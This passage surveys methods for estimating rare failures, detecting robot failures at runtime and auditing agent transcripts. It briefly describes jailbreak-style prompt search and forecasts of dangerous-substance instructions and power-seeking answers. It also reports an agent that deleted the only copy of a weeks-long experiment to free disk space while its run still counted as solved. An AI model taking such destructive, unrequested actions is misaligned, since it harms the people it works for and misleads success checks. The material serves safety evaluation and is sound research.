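Suppose the robot's arm has to drift through six levels before it knocks a glass off the table, and one in ten runs that reach a level go on to the next. The failure rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. In the ideal case, every saved state at a level has the same chance of leading to the next. If we use n partial runs per level to estimate the share that go on, the squared relative error of each estimate is 0.9/(0.1n), or 9/n, and the six squared errors add up to about 54/n. A 10% relative error in the failure rate requires n = 5,400, or about 32,000 partial runs in total, instead of 100 million full ones.

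The number of runs saved depends on where the levels are placed. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes that, for a given number of levels, the error is smallest when the same share of runs passes each one. If half the runs pass each of the first five levels, only 32 in a million of those that reach the sixth will pass it, and estimating the failure rate to within a 10% error takes nearly 19 million partial runs.

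Adaptive splitting chooses the levels as it goes. It discards the current runs that made the least progress and replaces them with copies of the others. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that, in an idealised setting, the estimate is still correct on average. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) finds that, with many runs, the estimate is as precise as one from splitting with the best-placed fixed levels.

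In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) tested adaptive splitting on a simulated 40-step lane change. A conventional planner drove the car with continuous controls, so this is not a result about cloning. All the randomness came from errors in detecting other vehicles, and the progress measure was how close the car came to breaking a traffic rule. The table gives estimates averaged over five repetitions and a reference rate from 100,000 ordinary runs.

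| Failure | Reference rate | Splitting | 250 ordinary runs | Learned importance sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Following too closely | 0.91% | 0.88% | 1.2% | 0.0007% |
| Braking unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0% | almost 0% |
| Holding up traffic | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0% | almost 0% |
| Driving faster than the traffic on the left | 0.005% | 0.035% | 0% | 0% |

Splitting's estimates were close to the reference values for the three more common failures, but its estimate for the rarest was about seven times the reference value. That reference value is rough because it is based on about five failures. The comparison with ordinary sampling favours splitting, because splitting began with 250 runs and then re-simulated parts of 25 more at every stage. Importance sampling kept producing more cases of holding up traffic as it learned, but its estimate for that failure fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy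 suggest that it had concentrated on a small set of unlikely failures.

### When splitting misses the route to failure

The ideal progress measure is the probability that a run will eventually fail, given its current state. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (Rolland and Simonnet, 2014) shows that with other measures, the error can rise sharply and the estimate can converge much more slowly. But the ideal measure equals the failure rate at the start of a run, so calculating it is as hard as the original problem. The engineer therefore has to guess which signs come before a failure.

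A wrong guess about how failures develop can be hard to notice. Suppose the robot fails in four runs in a million. In one of them the arm drifts into a glass, and in the other three it leaves a pan handle sticking out at step 150, which later jams the door. The engineer measures progress by drift and counts a jam as having passed every level. The later batches all start from states where the arm has drifted. Drift never starts before step 150, so the pan is already in place in those states, and a misplaced pan has to appear among the first 5,400 runs. The chance of that is only 1.6%. About 98 analyses in 100 will put the failure rate near one in a million. In the other two, a single jam raises the estimate to nearly 200 in a million. The estimates average out to the correct four in a million over many analyses, but hardly any single estimate is close to that.

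*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a test on language models, how much the choice of progress measure matters. The method pauses a batch of texts at fixed points during generation and groups them by the measure. It then gives each group about the same number of copies and divides the group's total probability among them. The estimate is correct on average for any measure, even a useless one.

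In one test, a 33-million-parameter story model continued a harmless opening with a toxic story about 12 times in a million. Each estimate of this rate used 14,336 samples. With random grouping of texts, about nine in ten estimates were zero, and the method needed five to six times as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision. Grouping by a toxicity score for the unfinished text also did worse than ordinary sampling, probably because the first few words of a toxic story can look harmless. The best version grouped texts by the model's internal activations at first and by the toxicity score later, and needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling.

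Even that version's estimates, which averaged 12.9 in a million, had a standard deviation of 20 in a million. The average was only 4% from the reference, but a developer who ran the analysis once could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Because these samples all come from the unaltered model, they remain valid if the engineer later decides that a chipped plate also counts as a failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling. Two methods that had tuned their sampling to the original threshold underestimated the probability of the widened event by about 60%, while the versions of splitting that used activations stayed within about 2%.

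The number of copies can also grow too large or fall to zero. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Dean and Dupuis, 2007) analyses a version in which every run that reaches a level splits into several. If each splits into ten and half of the copies reach the next level, one run becomes more than 15,000 after six levels. If only one copy in 100 reaches the next level, most analyses end with no failures and an estimate of zero. However, a weight in splitting can never exceed 1, whereas one missed route can make an importance weight arbitrarily large.

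Splitting requires the engineer to save and restore the complete state of the agent and its environment. For a language model that only writes text, the state is the text so far. For a simulated robot, it includes the position and speed of every object and anything the policy remembers. Outside a simulation, some changes can't be undone. A software agent can't take back an email it has sent, and an engineer can't return a real kitchen to the exact moment a plate began to slip. Replaying the agent's recorded actions may not recreate the state if the environment responds slightly differently.

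The copies also need randomness to diverge. If neither the robot nor the simulator has any, all 5,400 copies of a state will produce the same run. Innes and Ramamoorthy had a related problem with their rarest failure. When the program discarded too many or too few runs at a time, the remaining runs often all had the same score, so there was no better run to copy.

### Finding a failure without its frequency

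An adversarial search looks for conditions that make the agent fail, however unlikely they are. The engineer chooses a score that falls as failure gets closer, such as the gap between the dishwasher door and the nearest dish. The search program runs the robot in a kitchen, then keeps changing the kitchen and rerunning the robot to lower the score until the door jams. It may use optimisation, path planning or reinforcement learning to choose the changes. The search works only if the score starts to fall before a failure and the program can vary the conditions that matter.

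*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato and colleagues, 2018) presents an early adversarial method for learned agents. Corso, Kim and colleagues cite it as importance sampling that controls a small set of fixed parameters. In the kitchen example, such a method could choose where the dishes start, but not a separate knock at every step. Adaptive stress testing chooses a disturbance at every step, and its score also rewards likely disturbances so that it finds the most likely failure. When Corso, Kim and colleagues tried it on the pendulum, it mostly found falls to one side.

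Searches for failures in language models often vary the prompt. Yang and colleagues describe one method that uses the model's gradients to adjust a string of characters at the end of a prompt, and another in which a second language model keeps refining the prompt until the target model misbehaves. They instead keep the prompt fixed and use altered copies of the model to search over outputs, which can reveal concrete ways the original model might fail by chance.

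A successful search does not show how often the failure occurs. The program might discover that the door jams when a fork lies at one exact angle and two knocks hit the arm within a second. If that happens once in a trillion runs, repairing it will make no noticeable difference. A search that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret, because the program may have varied the wrong conditions or got stuck. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) calls the measurement of probabilities "estimation" and the study of what rare outputs are like "exploration".

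Search can still improve an estimate. If it finds the protruding pan handle, the engineer can add the handle's angle to the progress measure and repeat the splitting analysis that missed it. The probability of the discovered conditions, if known, also gives a lower limit on the failure rate, though other conditions may cause far more failures.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small sample

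A developer may test 1,000 queries on a language model that will later receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the test queries to forecast the risk across the larger number. For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 nearly always looks safe in a single trial, but the measured probability shows how close the model is to failing.

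Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls along a straight line:

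ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The highest score among n queries should be close to the score that a share 1/n of all queries exceed. Setting the share to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The paper prints the b with a minus sign, which doesn't follow from its preceding line.)

In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at least 10^−4. The exponent's magnitude has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

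Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer to each query, using two Claude chat models and their two base models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The Gumbel forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average (a factor of about 50). A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries, was off by 2.4 powers of ten. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they give developers false confidence.

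Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given probability were better, with errors of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3 to 4 for the simpler method. In another test, the team used system prompts to give a model different jobs and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points in the case where a developer most needs a forecast, when no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

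The method can also help direct an adversarial search. Jones and colleagues used it to forecast whether they would find a worse query by spending a fixed budget on many attempts by a cheap model or on fewer attempts by an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that succeeded more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

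All these forecasts extend over at most three orders of magnitude and assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

### More queries are different from more steps

The extreme-value argument does not justify using short runs to forecast failures in long ones. It treats queries as repeated draws from one distribution, so the next 99,000 are of the same kind as the first 1,000. But the steps of a run depend on one another, and step 980 can involve a situation that never occurs before step 100. If every trial stops at step 100, a forecast for a million trials still covers only the first 100 steps.

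An engineer could apply the method across kitchens by treating each kitchen as a query and the robot's chance of failing a full run there as the query's elicitation probability. Tests in 1,000 kitchens might then give a forecast for the worst of 100,000. But if the robot makes 100 runs in each kitchen, a kitchen where it fails once in 10,000 runs will show no failures 99% of the time. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probability of a given answer directly from the model. An engineer can't read the probability of a jammed door that way, but could use importance sampling or splitting to estimate the small failure probability in each kitchen.

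### Choosing a method for each kind of late failure

Splitting works best when small deviations add up, because distance from the operator's path is a natural measure of progress toward failure. The engineer still has to check for failures that happen without any drift.

Splitting doesn't help with a rare mistake that can happen at any step, because the state just before it looks like any other, so there is no reason to copy one run over another. Importance sampling can work very well here, even over a long run. Suppose that at each of 1,000 steps, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that something knocks the arm and causes the run to fail. If the simulator raises this chance to one in a thousand and ends each run at the first knock, 63% of runs fail, and the largest weight among these is only 2.7 times the smallest. About 70 runs then give a 10% error. The engineer has to know which event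 to make more likely, and an adversarial search may help find it.

If an early mistake causes a much later failure, the engineer can separately measure how often the mistake occurs and how often it leads to the failure. In runs stopped at step 150, the robot might leave the pan handle out once in 10,000 runs. The engineer then saves the states with the misplaced pan and continues each one many times to step 1,000. If 40% of the continuations end with a jammed door, this mistake causes about 4 failures in 100,000 runs. This method is splitting with the misplaced pan as the only intermediate level, so someone must first have identified the pan as a possible cause of the jammed door.

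When a situation arises only late in the task, the engineer can restart from saved states instead of repeating the early steps. Saving the state at step 950 in 100 full runs and continuing each one 100 times gives 10,000 attempts at shutting the door, for about as many steps as 600 full runs. But the attempts cover only 100 arrangements of dishes, and an arrangement that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of being absent. An adversarial search can find an arrangement that jams the door, but the engineer needs more full runs to learn how often the robot loads the dishes that way.

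## Raising an alarm during a run

Tests before release can show how often the robot fails, but they can't stop a run in which it is about to jam the dishwasher. A *failure detector* monitors a run as it happens. At each step it computes a *score* from what the robot has observed and planned so far, and raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a *threshold*. Engineers want alarms in as many failed runs and as few successful ones as possible, and early enough to prevent damage.

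The experiments below all use robots that take continuous actions and were trained only by imitation, but the method for setting the threshold works for any kind of action or training.

### What the score can measure

One option is to measure how unfamiliar the current observation is. FIPER, a detector presented in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), measures this with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful runs. The two outputs nearly agree on familiar observations and usually differ on unfamiliar ones, such as a plate on the floor, so the size of the difference serves as the score.

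FIPER also samples many plans for the same observation, divides the space around the robot into cells, and computes the entropy of the planned hand positions across those cells. Variance would be a poor measure because a robot that can pass a glass on either side produces widely separated plans even when both are good. The entropy is 1 bit if 32 samples fall evenly into two cells, however far apart the cells are, and 5 bits if they fall into 32 different cells. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores, each summed over recent steps, exceed their thresholds.

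If a robot plans a chunk of actions and replans before finishing it, successive plans overlap, and a detector can also measure how much they disagree. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean squared difference between the two plans. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) compares the distributions of many sampled plans and adds up the differences from the start of the run. Comparing distributions avoids raising an alarm just because one sampled plan passes a glass on the left and the next passes it on the right.

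A robot that keeps closing its gripper on empty air may still have consistent plans. Agia therefore adds a progress monitor, a vision-language model that classifies the run as failing or not from the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The combined detector is called Sentinel. The progress monitor is slow, taking 14 seconds on average to respond.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on successful demonstrations to predict the camera image a few steps later from recent images and the robot's commands. Its score is high when the actual image is an unlikely result of those commands.

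Another approach is to train a predictor on failed runs. Huang and colleagues cite SAFE, which does this using the internal features of a robot's policy. Such a predictor can learn which signs precede a failure, instead of treating everything unusual as a danger. But Römer and colleagues point out that producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that nobody can collect examples of every kind. Collecting examples is even harder when failures are rare and happen late in a run. If the table-clearing robot fails once in 10,000 runs, an engineer would probably have to generate the examples in a simulator, by splitting or importance sampling.

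### Setting a threshold for 1,000 steps

Suppose the score has an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold at each step of a successful run. A 1,000-step run then has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, because 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step.

High scores often come in bursts, so the true share of runs with a false alarm can be much lower than this calculation suggests. Zheng and colleagues set their threshold so that a chosen share of all the steps in ten successful runs would exceed it. With a share of 5%, harmless jumps in the score between parts of a task kept setting off the detector. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs it flagged and the share of successful runs it did not flag, was only 0.51, when chance would give 0.5. With a share of 0.1%, balanced accuracy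 rose to 0.95, and only about 2% of successful runs had a false alarm, a figure that could not have been predicted from the per-step share alone.

*Conformal calibration* avoids the problem by treating each run as a single observation. The engineer records n successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. The threshold is the peak in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run at or below δ. Huang and colleagues used 19 runs per task and δ = 0.05, so their threshold for each task was the highest of the 19 peaks (20 × 0.95 = 19).

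If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20. The chance that it exceeds all the others and causes a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20. This bound holds for any horizon and any dependence between the scores within a run.

However, the calibration runs must be as long as the real ones. Suppose an engineer calibrates for a 5% false-alarm rate on 100-step runs and then lets the robot work for 1,000 steps. If each stretch of 100 steps has the same independent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

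Calibrating on full runs raises the threshold, which makes faint signs of failure harder to detect. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, a 5% false-alarm rate per run requires a threshold 3.3 standard deviations above the mean for 100-step runs and 3.9 for 1,000-step runs.

With n calibration runs, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing 1% takes 99 successful runs. Agia, and Römer and colleagues, used only ten runs for their real-robot tasks, which can guarantee about 9% at best. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so the actual rate for a particular set can be higher. With 19 runs and the highest peak as the threshold, the guaranteed rate is 5%, but the actual rate will exceed 10% for about one set in seven.

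None of this guarantees that the detector catches failures. A detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, so it meets the guarantee. The calibration uses only successful runs, so the scores in a failed run may all stay below the threshold. Agia notes that a guarantee of detection would require failed runs too. In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures. The 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for similar failures is still 26%, and the test gives no bound for other kinds.

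### Results on robots

The table summarises the main tests. FIPER's figures are averages over five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped block, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. Rewind-IL's figures are averages over six tasks, such as putting a hammer in a drawer, on a real two-armed robot.

| Detector | Test | Failed runs caught | False alarms in successful runs |
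|---|---|---:|---:|
| FIPER, best-performing threshold | 5 tasks, 1,540 runs | 92% | 35% |
| FIPER, constant conformal threshold | the same runs | 59% | 13% |
| Sentinel | real chair-pushing, 20 runs | 100% | 10% |
| Rewind-IL | 6 real tasks | 92% | 2% |
| Surgical detector, wrist camera | 4 tasks, 400 runs | 95.6% | 2.5% |

The conformal guarantee does not cover FIPER's best-performing threshold, which changes during the run. The guarantee applies to constant thresholds, but FIPER's constant threshold missed four failures in ten and produced more false alarms than the 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues had aimed for. They attribute the extra false alarms mainly to testing under conditions absent from the calibration runs, such as blocks of a different size. They also used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity score and to set its threshold, which the guarantee does not allow. Because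 they chose the threshold type and the number of recent steps to sum based on results from these same tasks, FIPER may do worse on new ones.

The surgical detector's results depend heavily on the camera. With a fixed camera, it caught only 46% of failures. With a wrist camera, it caught 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced by itself and 98.7% of the 230 that Huang and colleagues caused deliberately, for example by moving the tissue or forcing the gripper open.

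These runs were mostly much shorter than the table-clearing job. The longest runs in FIPER's tasks had between 22 and 120 planning steps, and the robot carried out four or eight actions per step, so no run exceeded about 560 actions. Huang and colleagues say that longer tasks, such as suturing, still need testing.

When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose the table-clearing robot fails in 1% of runs. In 1,000 runs, a detector with FIPER's best rates would raise about 9 correct alarms and 350 false ones. With the surgical detector's rates, it would raise about 10 correct alarms and 25 false ones. Someone who has to check every alarm in person might tolerate the second detector but would probably switch off the first.

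### Drift in which every step looks normal

A robot whose arm drifts slightly to the left at each step may never produce a high score. Suppose the score in a successful run varies independently from step to step around zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and drift raises its average by 0.3. With a threshold of 3.9, 200 steps of drift have about a 3% chance of setting off an alarm.

Adding up the scores from the start of the run works much better. A threshold of 62 on the sum gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% over 1,000 steps. Drift adds 0.3 per step on average, so the sum typically reaches the threshold after about 200 steps. If the drift were a tenth as strong, this would take about 2,000 steps, twice the length of the task.

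The example assumes that a successful run's scores average zero. Agia's consistency score is never negative, so its sum keeps growing even in a successful run. Römer and colleagues found that such sums detect failed runs late, mostly because failed runs last longer than successful ones. An engineer could correct for this by first subtracting the average score of successful runs at the same stage.

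Summing doesn't help if drift leaves the score unchanged. An arm that drifts smoothly can have consistent plans, and the view may stay familiar until the hand is well off course. Huang and colleagues tested drift by adding a constant sideways bias to the robot's movements. Their wrist-camera detector caught all 20 drifting runs in a task with a ring and all 10 in a task with a shunt (a small tube). They also adapted two scores from FIPER. Neither caught any of the drifting ring runs, but the unfamiliarity score caught 9 of the shunt runs and the entropy score caught 5.

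This is encouraging, but the drift was not slow, because the detector detected it within half a second on average. The bias also made the robot move differently from its commands, which is what the score is designed to measure. If the policy itself commands a slightly wrong movement, the image will match the command, and the score may stay low until the robot is far from any position in the demonstrations. None of the four studies tests drift that takes minutes to become dangerous.

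### A new plate that does no harm

A robot trained on white plates may handle blue ones well, but a detector that measures only unfamiliarity could raise an alarm every time. In Agia's simulated box-closing task, three detectors compared the robot's observations with those from successful runs. When Agia changed the size of the box, all three raised an alarm in every run that the robot completed successfully. The consistency score did so in only 7% of those runs and still caught 99% of the failures.

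Zheng and colleagues found a similar contrast in a task with a pencil and a notebook. An unfamiliarity score like FIPER's raised false alarms in 93% of successful runs, while their plan-disagreement score raised none. Their method was weaker on towel folding, where it caught only half the failures. Cloth can move in many ways, so the plans changed more from step to step even in successful runs, and failures were harder to detect.

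FIPER deals with harmless novelty by raising an alarm only when both of its scores are high. If either score alone could trigger the alarm, 95% of successful runs would have a false alarm. Requiring both lowered this to 35%, and the alarm still caught 91% of failures.

FIPER may miss failures where the robot is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar state. If the robot drops a plate and carries on as if still holding it, the view is unfamiliar but the sampled plans may all agree, so FIPER would not raise an alarm. Agia's consistency score has the same weakness. It caught only 44% of failures in tests where the robot mostly acted consistently but made no progress. Adding the progress monitor raised this to 93%, with false alarms in a further 7% of successful runs.

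### Which alarms come in time

Most of these studies do not measure the warning time that matters, which is the interval between the alarm and the moment when nobody can prevent the damage. FIPER's alarms came on average after 30% of the maximum run length, but the fatal mistake may have come earlier. Sentinel's alarms in the chair-pushing task came after 9.6 seconds on average, and Agia says the method is meant to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

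The surgical study does measure the delay from the start of each failure, which averaged 0.98 seconds with the wrist camera. That may be soon enough to stop a robot that has begun pulling on the wrong tissue, but it is too late for a plate dropped from counter height, which hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

Stalls and failed grasps usually leave much more time. If the robot is stuck with its gripper closed on empty air, even a progress monitor that takes 20 seconds can alert someone before the dishes are damaged.

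A run that recovers after an alarm is the best evidence that an alarm can come in time. In Rewind-IL, a vision-language model first marks safe points in the demonstrations, such as the moment just after a successful grasp. When the alarm sounds, the robot moves its arms back to their position at the most recent safe point it has passed, discards its plan and tries again. In 20 runs of each of the six tasks, this raised the average success rate from 67% to 80%. When an operator interfered until part of the task failed, for instance by reopening a drawer, success rose from 18% to 77%.

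The alarm helped little without a good place to return to. A variant that backed up only until the score fell below the threshold succeeded 21% of the time with an interfering operator, barely better than with no recovery.

Rewinding returns the robot's arms to their last safe position but does not put the dishes back. The robot can retry a missed grasp, because the cup is still on the table, but rewinding can't repair a broken plate. It would also do little about the protruding pan handle. If the pan looks normal, the robot's plans stay consistent and the loading runs on schedule, the first alarm will probably come only when the door jams. Rewinding at that point would only let the robot push the door against the same handle again. A person who reads the recording afterwards may still be able to trace the jam back to the pan.

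## Auditing recorded runs

If a recorded run ends with a jammed dishwasher, a reader knows that the run failed and can trace the jam back to the pan that caused it. The record of a language-model agent often shows no obvious failure to trace back from. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computing. The run still counted as solved because the agent finished the build.

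In one study of 2,518 agent runs, 343 solved the task despite a mistake along the way, about three in ten of all solved runs. In about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the final step showed no sign that anything had gone wrong. Auditors therefore need to read some successful runs and to look well before the end of the failed ones.

The agents in this section choose discrete tokens, and their developers almost certainly trained them with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so the bounds for behavior cloning don't apply to them.

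### Tracing a wrong answer through a transcript

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, print parts of a 43-message transcript in which a search agent answers a trick question. The question asks for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because Fermat's Last Theorem says that two positive cubes never add up to a cube. Numbering starts at 0, and three of the messages matter most:

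- In message 2, the agent correctly takes "cube number" to mean a perfect cube. It rejects 1,729, which is a sum of two cubes in two ways but is not itself a cube. It also makes an arithmetical slip, suggesting that 2³ + 16³ might be 1,024, when the sum is 4,104.
- In message 24, after its searches have found no example, the agent considers that there may be none. It then reasons that quizzes often misuse the phrase "cube number" and that the expected answer is probably 1,729. From then on it looks for support for that number.
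- In message 42, it answers 1,729.

The *first error* is the slip in message 2, which does no harm because the agent never uses the result. The *decisive error* is in message 24, where the human annotator also placed it. If the agent had kept to perfect cubes there, it could still have reached the right answer. The *first visible symptom* is the final answer, because anyone who checks only results would notice nothing earlier.

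An engineer who fixes the symptom might add a check on final answers, which would catch the mistake 18 messages late. Across all the failed runs that Liang and colleagues annotated, agents made an average of 16.7 tool calls after the decisive error. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports a similar delay for harmful actions, which the agent usually decides on before the step that carries them out.

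### Rerunning from a repaired step

Reading a transcript can suggest which error was decisive, and rerunning the agent can test the suggestion:

1. Restore the agent and its environment to their state just before the suspected step.
2. Replace that step with a corrected one and let the agent continue to the end. Do this many times, because the agent's later choices are partly random.
3. Restore the same state, keep the original step, and let the agent continue the same number of times.
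4. Compare the two success rates.

Suppose the search agent succeeds in 70 of 100 reruns with message 24 corrected, and in 20 of 100 without the correction. The correction raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, give or take about 12. Ten reruns of each would be much weaker evidence, because a difference as large as 7 successes against 2 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Correcting only the slip in message 2 should leave the success rate roughly unchanged.

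The reruns in line 3, which *ReplayRCA* (2026) calls a paired placebo, are necessary because an agent sometimes recovers without help. Holding the earlier steps fixed also matters because a complete rerun takes a lot of compute and, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out, may diverge from the original run for reasons unrelated to the repair.

Liang and colleagues ran a related experiment on 213 questions that a search agent, Kimi-K2.6, had answered wrongly. A fresh attempt with no guidance solved 9.4% of them. Resuming at the suspected step solved 17.4% with specific repair instructions, but only 5.6% with a general hint to reconsider. The specific instructions therefore helped, although a fresh attempt solved about half as many questions without them. The general hint did worse than a fresh attempt, which suggests that a resumed agent tends to stick to the flawed reasoning already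 in its transcript.

A rerun is reliable only to the extent that the restored state matches the original. Search results change from day to day, and software can have hidden state that the transcript doesn't record. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which reconstructed states are faithful enough for reruns, and does not treat matching observations as proof that a repair would work.

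Some failures have no single decisive error. Rahman and colleagues found no such error in 588 runs, about 43% of the failed runs. To account for interactions between steps, Shah estimates how much each step contributes across many combinations of repairs. In an artificial system where two steps jointly caused the failure, the method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing. This confirms the calculation where the answer is known, but a real agent may take hundreds of steps, and each combination of repairs needs its own reruns.

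### Three collections of transcripts

Wang, Bai and colleagues built the HORIZON benchmark to study how failures change as tasks get longer (*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, 2026). They lengthened tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together, then ran GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. Of the 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed. A language-model judge read the failed runs and sorted them into seven types. Planning errors were the most common type for both agents, at 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude-4-Sonnet's.

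Human annotators checked only 40 of the failed runs. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's κ, is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.61 between two annotators and 0.84 between the judge and one annotator. With 40 runs, either figure could easily be off by 0.15. Because the two annotators often disagreed, close agreement with one of them doesn't establish that the judge was right. The failure types also overlap, since forgetting an instruction may lead an agent to make a bad plan.

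Rahman and colleagues had people mark where each run in their benchmark, TRAVERSE, first went wrong. Of the 2,518 runs, 1,851 are on computer-terminal tasks, 565 on software repair and 102 on biological data analysis. Two annotators worked independently, and a third settled disagreements. A step counts as a mistake if the agent commits to something that is wrong given the evidence it has at the time and that leads away from a solution. The search agent's arithmetic error would not count under this rule. Agreement between annotators (κ) was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

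The benchmark contains 1,423 of these runs, including many without a mistake. Six large language models searched each run for the first mistake. The best of them identified the exact step in 26.8% of the flawed software runs and 32.3% of the flawed terminal runs. Counting any answer within three steps of the mistake as correct raised the best scores to about 50%. Rahman and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Scout, on their labels and report that it locates mistakes better than the large models.

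Labels that track progress on the task can overlook harm, so an auditor has to ask about harm directly. In a separate safety audit, a model judge found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. More than half were in steps that the labels marked as correct. Two judges also disagreed on how many solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, with one finding 3 and the other 14.

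SearchAuditBench, a benchmark by Liang and colleagues, contains only failed runs. Eight open-weight models made 3,500 attempts at hard search questions, and an automatic evaluator marked 1,674 answers as wrong. Annotators kept 1,243 of these runs. A language model suggested likely errors in each run, and one annotator accepted, changed or rejected the suggestions. The annotator recorded the critical step, one of six causes, and a repair. The critical step is the earliest decision whose correction would have made it possible to reach the right answer. The annotators identified it by reading the runs and did not rerun the agents to test their judgments.

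In this collection, 45.9% of the critical errors fall in the final third of the run, so an audit that stopped two-thirds of the way through would miss nearly half of them. But in 210 runs the critical step was the final answer, and without those runs the share drops to about 35%, close to an even spread. The timing also depends on the cause. The final third contained 66% of the errors where the agent accepted an answer that broke one of the question's conditions, compared with 30% of the failures to search in the right place.

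An audit of a transcript is fully right if it locates the error to within a few messages, names the correct cause and proposes a repair that meets every requirement on a checklist. The strongest existing auditing method, using GPT-5.5, got 26.6% of cases fully right. SearchAuditor, which compares three separate readings of a transcript and checks them against the evidence, got 32.3%.

### Why the scores are not comparable

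| Benchmark | Runs | What the judge has to find | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HORIZON | 3,132, of which 1,995 failed | Type of failure | κ = 0.84 with one annotator, on 40 runs |
| TRAVERSE | 1,423, with and without mistakes | Exact first mistake, if any | 26.8% (software), 32.3% (terminal) |
| SearchAuditBench | 1,243, all failed | Critical step, cause and repair | 26.6% (best existing method), 32.3% (SearchAuditor) |

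The two scores of 32.3% measure different things. A judge on TRAVERSE has to name one exact step and may wrongly report that the run has no mistake. An auditor on SearchAuditBench is told that the run failed and has some leeway in locating the error, but must also explain and repair it. HORIZON's κ does not measure whether the judge can find the step where the mistake occurred.

The benchmarks also differ in which step is marked as the failure. In one of HORIZON's example transcripts, a shopping agent must report the cost of a cancelled order. At step 4 it leaves the order page too early, and it later repeats the mistake. At step 32 it reads the correct total but navigates away again before reporting it, and it eventually reaches the 60-step limit. Wang and colleagues mark the last step as the failure. An auditor looking for the first mistake would mark step 4, and one looking for the last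 good chance to finish might choose step 32.

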